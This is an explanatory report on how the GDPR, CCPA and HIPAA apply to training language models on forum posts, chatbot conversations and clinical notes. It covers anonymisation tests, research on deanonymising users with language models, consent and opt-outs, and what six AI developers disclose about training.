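# Training language models on user text under GDPR, CCPA and HIPAA

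## How user text reaches a language model, and which law applies to it

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it by ordinary people. User text is what people write on a platform or to a chatbot, including what they write about others. Clinical text is free-text medical records, such as doctors' notes and discharge summaries. Both contain many facts about identifiable people, so privacy law can apply to them.

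The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), passed in 2018 and strengthened by a ballot measure in 2020, gives Californians rights over the information companies hold about them. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US federal law passed in 1996, protects health information only when certain people or organizations hold it. The United States has no general federal privacy law to cover what HIPAA and state laws leave out.

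### From a post to a trained model

Text passes through six stages on its way into a model and out again:

1. Collection copies the text into the developer's systems, by crawling websites, exporting a platform's database, logging chats or receiving files from a client.
2. Storage keeps those copies, often in several versions and with dates and account names attached.
3. Filtering throws out duplicates, unwanted languages and poor or toxic pages, and sometimes masks names and email addresses.
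4. Pre-training runs what remains through the model, adjusting its weights (billions of numbers) so that it predicts each next fragment of text better.
5. Fine-tuning repeats the adjustment on a much smaller set of example conversations and rated answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.
6. Deployment puts the model in front of users, whose new conversations can go back to the first stage.

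*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training collections of up to trillions of tokens (word fragments), most of which overlap with the Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of part of the open web. The archive leans towards wikis, news sites, blogs and other places where users write the content, and many of the people who wrote its text don't know that developers train models on it. Filtering does not reliably remove private information. One common method scores each page by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts its text, and drops the pages it predicts poorly. Because this tests style, a well-written post about a neighbour's divorce passes. In several widely used collections, more than half of the documents occur more than once, and some contain email and IP addresses.

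Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, and their origin is usually clearer. A typical record contains a user's prompt, two model answers and a person's choice between them. Some records come from volunteers who knew what they were contributing to, such as the more than 13,000 people who wrote for OpenAssistant Conversations, an open project begun in 2022. Others can come from the logs of a commercial chatbot, whose users wanted help with a problem and may never have thought about training.

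The legal questions arise before stage four. The GDPR and the CCPA both define processing as any operation on personal data, so storing a post counts, as does running a filter to strip the names from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a similar point about later stages. It distinguishes seven states of information, from collected to inferred, generated and acted upon, and argues that each change of state alters the questions of provenance, legal basis and retention.

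### Four sources

It matters a great deal where the text came from, mainly because of what the holder and the writer know about each other.

People whose text is scraped from the web have no account with the scraper, which often has no practical way to contact them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), where national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, adopted draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI in July. Its definition of scraping, as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, covers automated extraction from public services, including forums, social media and personal websites.

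A platform that trains on its own users' posts has terms of service, a login and usually an email address for each author, so it can tell them about a new use and offer them a choice. Its archive may include posts written long before anyone thought of training a chatbot on them.

Chatbot conversations are more private than posts because the user writes to a machine, with no audience, and may describe symptoms, debts or a quarrel with a named colleague.

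Clinical text differs again because a clinician writes it about a patient, for the patient's care. The developer usually holds it on behalf of a hospital.

### Whom the GDPR binds

The GDPR applies to personal data regardless of who wrote the text or whether it is public. A separate test determines whether a given text still identifies anyone. Web scraping therefore almost always falls within the regulation's subject matter, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's reading of the draft guidelines. Article 3 separately defines the regulation's geographic scope in two ways.

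Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers an organisation that processes data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as an office or subsidiary, wherever its servers are. The establishment's work must be closely linked to the processing. *When does GDPR apply to a non-EU entity?*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives the example of a local branch whose marketing makes the foreign company's service profitable. One employee who happens to live in Paris is not enough, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary of the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on territorial scope.

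Article 3(2) covers organisations with no EU establishment if their processing relates to offering paid or free goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Coverage depends on where the person is, not on their citizenship or residence, according to JD Supra's report on the EDPB's guidance. An American in Berlin who uses a German-language chatbot has GDPR rights against its provider, while a German patient in a Californian hospital normally has none against the hospital.

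It is not clear how far Article 3(2) of the GDPR reaches a developer in, say, Texas that scrapes the whole web. The EDPB does not regard every online collection of data about Europeans as monitoring. In a draft passage quoted by Mondaq, it wrote that the word implies "a specific purpose in mind for the collection and subsequent reuse" of data about someone's behaviour. A developer gathering text in bulk can argue that it is not monitoring anyone in particular. That argument weakens once the developer sells the finished model in Europe, because training then relates to a service on offer there. But Article 3(2) refers to offering services to "such data subjects", meaning the people whose data the organisation processes, and a lawyer could dispute whether this covers a blogger who never opened the chatbot. For a product open to the whole European public, the broader reading, which includes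 the blogger, seems better.

The EDPB tests each processing activity separately, so one company can be inside the GDPR for its chatbot and outside it for something else.

Where the GDPR applies, a company's duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A company that scrapes pages to train its own model is a controller, and so is one that buys pages already scraped. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines cover both, according to the law firm Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026). A contractor that summarises documents for a client is normally a processor, but if it uses the documents to train a model for its own purposes, Article 28(10) makes it the controller for that use. A processor outside the EU is not subject to the GDPR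 merely because its client is European, but the client must still bind it by contract.

### Whom the CCPA binds

The CCPA protects residents of California, including those who are temporarily elsewhere, and places its main duties on a "business". According to CPPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, published by the California Privacy Protection Agency, that means a for-profit organisation that does business in the state, collects residents' personal information, decides why and how to use it, and meets at least one of these thresholds:

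- gross annual revenue of at least $26.625 million in the preceding year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more residents or households;
- earning half or more of its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

The agency adjusts the dollar figure for inflation every two years (law firm Orrick, *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025*, 2024), so the next change is due in January 2027. The law firm Jackson Lewis reports that the state attorney general interprets the law as counting revenue from outside California as well. Non-profits and government agencies generally fall outside the law.

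The CCPA's second threshold for being a "business" counts buying, selling and sharing personal information, but not collecting it, according to the current definitions in *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025), reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA. ("Sharing" here means passing data on for advertising that follows people across websites.) A start-up with $5 million in revenue could therefore log the chats of a million Californians, train on them and sell only access to the model without becoming a "business". A forum that licenses its members' private messages to a model developer for money, however, is selling personal information, which counts toward the threshold.

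The CCPA doesn't cover most public text, because its definition of "personal information" excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. The GDPR has no such exclusion, and this is the largest difference between the two laws for scraped pages.

The CCPA's counterpart to a processor is a "service provider", which handles personal information for a business under a written contract that forbids it to sell the information or use it for unrelated purposes. Under the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a company without a compliant contract is not a service provider, and giving it the data may count as a sale. The regulations let a service provider use a client's data to improve the service it provides to that client, as long as it does not use the data to perform services for anyone else.

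### Whom HIPAA binds

Whether HIPAA applies depends first on who holds the information. The current regulation, eCFR's *§ 160.102 Applicability*, applies to health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and health care providers who send health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. These are called covered entities. A business associate is a contractor that creates, receives, maintains or transmits identifiable health information for a covered entity. Identifiable health information held by a covered entity or business associate is protected health information (PHI). Anyone else "does not have to comply with the HIPAA Rules", according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

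A psychologist who takes only cash and sends no electronic claims may fall outside HIPAA, and a software company may be covered for one product but not for another. HHS's *Health App Use Scenarios & HIPAA* (2016) describes a developer that runs a records app for a health plan and also offers a version directly to the public. The developer is a business associate for the plan's app but not for the consumer version, as long as it keeps the two sets of information separate. In another scenario, a patient downloads her records from her doctor's portal and uploads them to an app she chose herself, and the app's developer has no HIPAA duties.

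HIPAA's protection does not follow health information wherever it goes, even if the information came from a hospital. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, says this in its guidance for health apps, and adds that its own ban on unfair and deceptive practices still applies to most app developers.

### One sentence in several hands

Take the sentence "My epilepsy came back in March", from a woman who lives in California.

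When a patient tells her neurologist something and the neurologist types it into the hospital's records, HIPAA applies to that text. The CCPA does not, because it exempts protected health information that a covered entity or business associate collects (the provision is on FindLaw). The GDPR does not apply either if the hospital offers no goods or services to people in the EU.

A month later, on a long stay in Lisbon, she types the same words into a chatbot that its American maker also markets in Portugal. HIPAA does not cover this copy, because the maker is not working for her hospital. The GDPR applies because she is in the EU, and the CCPA applies because she is still a California resident, provided the maker meets one of the CCPA's thresholds. All three laws now cover her sentence, but no single copy can fall under all three because the CCPA exempts PHI. A copy can fall under the GDPR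 and either HIPAA or the CCPA.

If a Californian posts about her epilepsy on a public forum, the CCPA largely stops covering that information. If she instead tells a friend in confidence and the friend posts it, she has a fair argument that it remains her personal information, because the CCPA excludes what a confidant makes public only if she had not restricted it to a specific audience. When a man in Ohio tells a small local start-up's app about his epilepsy, perhaps none of the three laws applies, although the information is just as sensitive.

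### Different starting points

Where they do apply, the laws start from different defaults. Under the GDPR, using personal data is unlawful unless the controller has one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent or legitimate interest, which requires a balancing test but not consent. The controller must establish that basis before the use begins.

The CCPA mostly permits businesses to train models on user text. A business must give notice and keep its use reasonably necessary and proportionate. The purpose must be one people would expect, or one that is disclosed and compatible with the context in which the text was collected. The business must also honour people's requests to stop selling or sharing their information. It needs consent mainly for purposes outside those limits.

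HIPAA allows covered entities and their business associates to use protected health information (PHI) only as its rules permit or the patient authorises. It does not apply to other organisations that hold health information.

### An invented firm

Larkfield, an invented company in Sacramento with annual revenue of $80 million, illustrates the differences. It has no office in the EU, but it offers its products there in German and French and takes payment in euros. It holds 40 million posts on a public forum, going back to 2012, and 10 million conversations between consumers and its chatbot. It also handles 200,000 clinical notes for a Californian hospital, which pays it to draft summaries of them. Larkfield wants to train a language model on all of this.

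| Text | GDPR | CCPA | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped pages (any developer) | Yes, if Article 3 is met | Mostly no, as publicly available information | No, unless the developer holds them for a covered entity |
| Larkfield's 40 million forum posts | Yes, for people in the EU | Mostly no, for the same reason | No |
| Larkfield's 10 million conversations | Yes, for people in the EU | Yes, for California residents | No |
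| Larkfield's 200,000 clinical notes | No: a US service for a US hospital | No: exempt as PHI | Yes, with Larkfield as business associate |

The table holds only while Larkfield keeps its collections apart. In the HHS scenario, a consumer product falls outside HIPAA provided its data stay out of the product built for the covered entity. If Larkfield fed its chatbot conversations into the hospital's summarising tool, it could no longer rely on that scenario to keep the conversations outside HIPAA. Removing identifiers from the notes would also change the last row. The CCPA also exempts patient data that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard, but the exemption ends if anyone re-identifies the patients.

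## Testing whether text is personal data or anonymous

All three laws stop applying once text no longer identifies anyone, but they define that point differently. Deleting names from Larkfield's text before training may not be enough to meet all three definitions. HIPAA has two tests for health records, one of which is a fixed list of identifiers to remove. The GDPR has a single open-ended test, and the result depends on who holds the text and what they could find out with it.

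### The GDPR's two questions

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the board adopted in July, split the definition of personal data in Article 4(1) of the GDPR into two questions, whether the information relates to a person and whether that person is identified or identifiable. If either answer is no, the data are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply.

Information can relate to someone through its content, as a medical record does, or through its purpose, as when an official uses the value of a house to set the owner's tax. It can also relate to someone through its effect, as when location data that a taxi firm collects to plan better routes also shows when a driver takes breaks. User text nearly always relates to somebody. For example, a post complaining about a neighbour relates to both the neighbour and its author.

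Identifiability is harder to judge. Identifying a person means telling them apart from others in a given context, so that one could treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. On a street with many men in black suits and many people with dogs, there may be only one man in a black suit with a dog, and that description identifies him.

Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble, a person is identifiable if the controller or someone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, time and available technology. For text to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero. The Court of Justice has excluded means that are impossible, take disproportionate effort or are prohibited by law.

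The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly. It would still count illegal means where there is evidence, such as past break-ins at similar companies, that people use them. It does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as a legal prohibition, and it warns controllers against relying on a holder's lack of motive. A controller may have to consider rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists and foreign intelligence agencies, among others.

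Data are pseudonymous if they contain no names but someone could still link them to a person by using additional information, such as a key that matches codes to names. Whoever holds the key must treat the data as personal. Until 2025, it was much less clear whether the data were also personal for someone without the key.

### One dataset, two holders

The Court of Justice of the EU considered whether pseudonymised comments were personal data in *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which never received the database linking codes to people, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*. Several participants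 complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The EU's General Court annulled the reprimand in 2023, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in September 2025 and sent the case back.

The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). It also held that pseudonymous data are not personal "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. They can be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonably likely means of identifying the people. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify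 the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

Suppose Larkfield strips the names from its chatbot conversations and sells them to an independent laboratory that cannot reconnect them to customers. The conversations may then be anonymous for the laboratory but personal data for Larkfield, and Larkfield must still tell its users about the laboratory. If Larkfield instead hires a contractor to label the same conversations on its instructions, they are personal data for both companies, because the EDPB assesses a processor's data from the controller's perspective.

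### The Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a test of this kind into Article 4(1) of the GDPR, as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a holder that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

The last part went further than the EDPB's reading of the case law. The board thinks data become personal for the sender too if the sender is reasonably likely to pass them on and cannot rule out that the recipient has the means to identify people. This matters for training sets because developers sell, share and publish them.

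The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the proposal in a joint opinion. They argued that a definition should state what personal data are rather than what they are not, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed the proposed Article 41a, which would have let the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymous data stop being personal.

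The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments meet, dropped both changes and proposed a new Article 29a on pseudonymisation instead. Its agreed negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. None of this is law, because negotiations with the European Parliament cannot begin until Parliament has settled its own position.

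Supporters of the Commission's text see the Council's decision as a retreat. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued that the compromise would deliver less reform than the Commission proposed and leave the EDPB stronger. The practical loss is smaller than that suggests, because EDPS v SRB remains binding and already makes whether text is personal data depend on who holds it. Companies do lose the clearer protection for a holder whose recipients might be able to identify people.

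### The EDPB's draft method

The July guidelines update a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor and give controllers a procedure for testing a dataset. A controller first checks for obvious cases. A file that contains names, email addresses or phone numbers is personal data and needs no further test. Otherwise, the controller applies three criteria.

The *no record isolation* criterion is met if no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person. A record here means everything in the dataset known to relate to the same individual, even if it is spread over many rows. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* describes the EDPB's example of five patients, listed with sex, date of birth, postcode and an autoimmune diagnosis. Each combination occurs once, so the dataset fails the criterion.

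Under the *no linkage* test, the controller checks that no record can be linked, "with certainty or high likelihood", to a record of the same person in another dataset (William Fry, *The EDPB's anonymisation standard*). Answers to an opinion survey would usually pass if they include no demographic details, because the answers aren't recorded anywhere else.

Under the *no inference* test, nobody should be able to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights and interests and comes from the data about them, rather than from general knowledge or facts about the population. One may guess from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but that guess does not make the statement personal data about Connor. Location tracks without names fail this test, because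 the building where a phone spends every night shows where its owner lives.

The board also describes a more formal way to check an inference. Let *D* be the original dataset and *D'* the same dataset without John Smith's records. The controller runs the same anonymisation process *A* on both, producing *A(D)* and *A(D')*. If a prediction about Smith works equally well from either output, it depends on what people like him have in common. If it works only from *A(D)*, it depends on his own records, and *A(D)* relates to him.

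A dataset that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous, although Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the draft inconsistently uses both "can be presumed anonymous" and "may be anonymous". A dataset that fails one criterion may still be anonymous, so the controller must examine whether the weakness lets anyone single out a person. For example, a record may be unique without giving anyone a way to tell whose it is.

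### Two ways to apply the criteria

Under the contextual approach, the controller examines what each relevant holder could access, look up or pay others to do. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences between holders and assumes that someone can use any identification method that exists.

The contextual approach follows the legal standard, but a controller can wrongly declare data anonymous because it has overlooked something a holder of the data knows. With the simplified approach, a controller may instead protect data that the law does not cover. A controller can start with the simplified approach and use the contextual one only if it finds a problem. Failing the simplified test does not prove that the data are personal, so a complainant cannot rely on that failure as proof.

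The EDPB illustrates the contextual approach with a research institute that holds a table of diagnoses. Someone who knew a patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and that the patient was in the table, could link the patient to a diagnosis. The institute considers its staff, hackers, accidental recipients and the authorities, and finds that none of them would know who is in the table. Friends and relatives might know, but they are extremely unlikely to get hold of the table.

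Larkfield could not reason this way about its forum posts. All the posts under one account form a single, often very long record, and hardly any two records will be alike. The originals are also public, so anyone who receives a copy without usernames can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the post and its account name. More than one person could write "My epilepsy came back in March", but an exact search of a public forum may return only one person. The same sentence from a private conversation is safer because outsiders have nothing to search, though Larkfield still has the original log.

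The board would also treat all of a mixed dataset as personal data unless the controller handles the anonymous and personal parts separately. Removing names counts as processing, so Larkfield needs a legal basis even to attempt it.

The consultation on the draft ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and the EDPB said it would publish the replies. No final version had appeared by early December. It could take a long time, since the board was still finalising its January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in early 2026, according to the IAPP.

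### Google's search data

The EDPB had to apply its thinking to real user text before it finished the guidelines. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines access to data on what people search for and click on, after anonymising the searchers' personal data. In April 2026 the Commission asked the board to comment on the rules it had proposed for this, and the board's chair replied on 5 May with 33 comments (Talus, 2026).

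The board wanted technical changes to the data, such as deleting identifiers and making details coarser, to remove most of the re-identification risk. Contracts with the recipients could then reduce the remaining risk, since the Commission would impose them through a legally binding act. The board noted that the recipients would include AI chatbots with search functions, which could affect how companies reuse the data and which means of re-identification are likely. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, the board called the click data "highly unique", suggested adding noise (small random changes) and asked whether rivals could train AI models on the data. The final decision of 16 July deletes timestamps and limits device types to three, but the published accounts do not mention added noise.

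Peter Craddock, a Brussels data lawyer, wrote on LinkedIn that the letter conflicts with the July guidelines, partly because the board accepted contracts as part of the anonymisation. The conflict looks smaller than he suggests, because the guidelines also let contracts supplement technical measures, and few companies have a contract that the Commission has made compulsory. The board warned that the measures might not be enough in other cases.

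His other objection is about whose data Google must anonymise, and the board answered that it must anonymise only the searcher's. A person whose name someone types into the search box stays identifiable, and the GDPR continues to protect them. That limit follows from the Digital Markets Act and doesn't help Larkfield, since a forum post that names the writer's sister is personal data about the sister even if nobody can trace the writer.

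### California's definition

The CCPA gives promises a larger role. Under section 1798.140(m) of California's Civil Code, information is "deidentified" if nobody could reasonably draw conclusions about a particular consumer from it or connect it to her in some other way. The business that holds it must also:

- take reasonable measures to ensure that nobody can associate the information with a consumer or household;
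- commit publicly to keeping it in deidentified form and not trying to re-identify it, except to test its own process;
- bind every recipient by contract to the same rules.

Deidentified information is not personal information, so the CCPA's duties do not apply to it. The opening words of the definition are strict, and a conversation that reveals its author's employer and home town might not meet them. But the standard is reasonableness, and the business has no list of outside attackers to consider. Larkfield could therefore honestly describe a set of conversations as deidentified in California while the same set remained personal data for it under the GDPR. The EDPB warns controllers against using the word "de-identified" for data that still identify people.

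### How software removes identifiers

Under both laws, developers start with software that finds identifiers in free text. Most tools combine several methods. Pattern rules catch identifiers with a regular form, such as email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers. Names have no fixed form, so a model trained on text with the names marked by hand labels each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. It uses the surrounding words to tell whether "Rose" is a woman, a flower or a verb. Newer tools give the whole passage to a large language model with instructions to find anything identifying.

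The tool then deletes each identifier or replaces it with a general label or an invented identifier. Many tools use the same placeholder for the same person throughout a text so that it still makes sense. This also links all the details about that person, which makes them easier to identify.

Developers measure tools that detect identifiers by recall, the share of identifiers in a text that the tool finds, and precision, the share of its findings that really are identifiers. They can raise recall by removing anything doubtful, but this also removes more ordinary text. Both figures come from hand-labelled test collections and may not hold for other kinds of text. A tool developed on edited news articles is likely to make more errors on forum posts, with their nicknames, misspellings and missing capital letters.

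Suppose that 8 million of Larkfield's 40 million posts contain one direct identifier each, and that its tool has a recall of 98%, a figure chosen for illustration. The tool would miss the identifier in 2% of those 8 million posts, or 160,000. If each post contained two identifiers and the tool missed them independently, about 317,000 posts would keep at least one. Even with a recall of 99.9% and only one identifier per post, 8,000 posts would still contain one. A second pass with a different tool would help, but less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, because an unusual name missed by one tool is likely to be missed by the other.

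Under the EDPB's approach, these leftovers alone make the dataset personal data if Larkfield cannot separate them from the rest. The other 32 million posts pose a different problem, because no tool of this kind removes what people disclose about their jobs, towns and hobbies.

### Identifying people without their names

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how much those disclosures reveal. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn accounts, because they could not ethically identify people who were trying to stay anonymous. They removed the links, handles and other direct identifiers but kept details such as institutions and interests. They then gave a description of each user to a language model with web search and asked it to identify the person.

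The model correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%) and gave 25 wrong names, for a precision of 90%. In nearly all the remaining cases it gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a second experiment, the researchers had a language model summarise each account's posts, searched a collection of LinkedIn profiles for similar ones, and had a model compare the best candidates and estimate its confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that only one match in a hundred was wrong (99% precision), this method found 45.1% of the users. An older method, adapted from a 2008 attack that matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from comparing the candidates. Matching Reddit users across film communities was much harder. At the same precision, the new method found 2.8% of them and the old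 one found none.

Lermen and colleagues caution that their test profiles are easier to identify than most. People who link their forum account to LinkedIn have little reason to hide their identity, and may write more freely about their work than people who use throwaway accounts. The 67% and 45.1% figures are therefore probably too high for the average user. In the main experiments, every user also had a true match among the candidates, which a real attacker could not assume.

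The researchers also ran a test on real redacted text, so they did not need to simulate anonymity. Anthropic had published 125 partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI. The researchers searched for 33 of the scientists and judged that they had correctly identified nine. Two more answers appeared to be wrong. This result is less certain because they had to check the matches by hand.

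Under the GDPR, precision matters at least as much as recall. In one of the EDPB's examples, a technique correctly infers an employee's salary, but the board does not count this as identification because the person using the technique cannot tell which employee it is. An attacker whose matches are right 99 times in 100 does know whom they have found. Under the draft, a technique can be effective even if it succeeds against only one person in a large dataset, so lower recall on more careful users would not make Larkfield's posts anonymous. A few dollars per person is also hard to call disproportionate effort. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further, and recommends that controllers periodically reassess their anonymised data.

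### Linking anonymous prompts

Chatbot conversations are shorter than forum histories, and outsiders usually cannot search them. The provider is better placed to identify who wrote a text, because it already holds earlier conversations from its registered users. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) examined services that pass on people's prompts without their account details or internet addresses, though the provider still sees the text of the prompts.

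The researchers collected more than 175,000 real conversations from two datasets and treated the latest quarter of each as anonymous. They converted every conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and looked for close matches among the earlier conversations of known users. With false matches limited to at most 10% of the people who were not among the known users, the method linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of software developers using coding agents and up to 10% of users of a general chatbot.

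The first figure comes from only about 30 developers, who probably return to the same projects repeatedly. The second comes from 500 to 1,500 people and is a better guide to Larkfield's customers. But it covers only people with at least one matched conversation, so the share of all conversations that the method linked could be lower. A false match rate of 10% is also high, and an operator who acted on these matches would often identify the wrong person.

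Pham and colleagues tried to prevent the matching by removing identifiers. One tool rewrites text in a uniform style, and another replaces names and smooths out signatures, emoji and unusual capitals. Neither meaningfully changed how many users the method found, presumably because the rewriting leaves the subject of a conversation intact.

Larkfield would therefore gain little by deleting the account numbers from its 10 million conversations while keeping the customers' earlier logs. Deleting those logs too would leave it with nothing to match the conversations against. But people mention their own names, employers and illnesses in the conversations, so Larkfield should still assume that the GDPR applies to the conversations of users in the EU.

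## Asking users for consent or offering an opt-out

Larkfield needs a legal basis before it can train on its forum posts or on the conversations of its users in the EU. Consent lets people decide for themselves, but the GDPR sets a high standard for it, and a developer can meet that standard for only a small part of a training corpus. The largest chatbot companies mostly train on consumers' conversations by default and let users opt out.

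### The conditions for valid consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR sets four conditions, and consent is invalid if it fails any of them. The EDPB, in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), explained what each requires:

- *Freely given*: the person can refuse, or withdraw later, without suffering for it.
- *Specific*: the person can accept one purpose and reject another. A purpose such as "improving user experience" is too vague, according to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary of the rules.
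- *Informed*: before agreeing, the person learns at least who the controller is, what it will do with which data, and that they can withdraw.
- *Unambiguous*: the person does something that clearly signals agreement. Silence, pre-ticked boxes and scrolling down a page do not count.

Article 7 also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a ticket agent collects consent to marketing with one click but makes customers phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw it, which breaks the rule. The controller must also be able to prove that each person agreed, so it needs a record of when they did and what they were shown. For sensitive data such as a diagnosis, consent must be explicit, for example in a written statement.

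### Why accepting the terms is not consent

Larkfield's users all clicked "I accept" when they opened their accounts. Even if the terms mentioned training, that click would not be valid consent under GDPR, because information that matters to the decision may not be hidden in general terms, and because users could not refuse the training and keep the account. GDPR presumes that consent is not freely given when a service depends on consent to something it does not need. The EDPB expects exceptions to be "highly exceptional".

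A controller can avoid the problem by itself offering a genuinely equivalent service without the extra use of data, but it cannot rely on a competitor's service. Small incentives are acceptable. For example, a shop may send personalised discounts to customers who share their preferences and ordinary discounts to everyone else. Larkfield could not, however, give a worse chatbot to people who withdraw consent. The board describes a lifestyle app that lost functions when a user revoked access to her movement data. It concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data.

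Larkfield might instead rely on Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, which allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person. This covers reading a question in order to answer it. The board interprets "necessary" strictly and requires a direct and objective link between the data and the contract with each individual. Training on last month's conversation does nothing for a user who already has the answer. The leading developers also serve users who opt out of training, which makes it hard to call training necessary, even if a company argues that steady improvement is part of what it sells. The contract basis would fit better if a novelist paid for a model tuned on her own books.

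Under GDPR, a company must choose between consent and legitimate interest as its legal basis before it collects the data. If its consent forms turn out to be invalid, the European Data Protection Board does not allow it to switch to legitimate interest to justify the same processing.

### Applying the conditions to a training corpus

Getting consent for scraped pages is close to impossible. Publishing a blog post does not mean agreeing to let a particular company train on it. The developer usually cannot contact the people who wrote the pages, and it would have to exclude text from everyone who did not answer.

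Larkfield can at least ask its chatbot users, but it would struggle to tell them what their text is for, because the same model could later power a homework tutor or a tool that screens job applicants. One answer is that training is itself the purpose, and anyone can understand "we will use your conversations to train our chatbot". This seems reasonable while Larkfield uses the model for its own chatbot. It works less well if Larkfield sells the conversations, because the EDPB requires the request to name every other controller that will rely on the consent. If the processing later changes considerably, the original consent is no longer valid and Larkfield must ask again.

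Withdrawal of consent is easy to offer but has a limited effect. When someone withdraws, the controller must stop the processing and, unless another legal basis covers it, delete the data. Processing that it lawfully completed before then remains lawful. According to Anthropic's help page *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a user of its Claude chatbot turns training off, the company leaves the user's stored chats out of future training runs, but the chats remain part of runs that have already started and models it has already trained. Whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on whether the finished model still contains the person's data. If it does, continuing to use the model looks like processing that should have stopped.

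### People who appear in other people's text

Users also write about people who never opened an account. A woman asks Larkfield's chatbot how to support her brother through rehab, and a manager pastes in an employee's email and asks for a tactful reply. The brother and the employee are identifiable, and the woman and the manager can't consent on their behalf.

In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic says it encourages users not to use its products to process personal data, which is unrealistic for someone who wants advice about a quarrel with a brother. Anthropic has a separate policy for people who are not users. Depending on where they live, they can ask for a copy of their data, ask for its deletion or object to its use, but the company warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex. A bigger obstacle is that the brother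 does not know about the conversation, so he has no reason to contact Anthropic.

Removing the names would still leave the details of the story. So even if all of Larkfield's users gave valid consent, the company would need another legal basis for much of what they wrote. It would also have to explain this, since the EDPB considers it unfair for a company to tell people it relies on their consent when it relies on something else.

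### What six developers disclosed

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined what Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI tell consumers about training. By some estimates, these companies' chatbots have nearly 90% of the US market. The researchers collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following links to related policies and help pages, and opening new accounts to find the documents users see at sign-up. They labelled the relevant passages by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the CCPA and partly from the GDPR, and a second team member reviewed each set of labels.

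| Developer | Trains on consumer chats by default | Opt-out | Keeps chats | Teenagers' chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Not specified | Indefinitely | Not addressed |
| Anthropic | Yes, since autumn 2025 | Yes | 30 days, or 5 years if used for training | No users under 18 |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default | Used only if they opt in |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Indefinitely | Not addressed |
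| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | For limited periods | Not used |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely | Not addressed |

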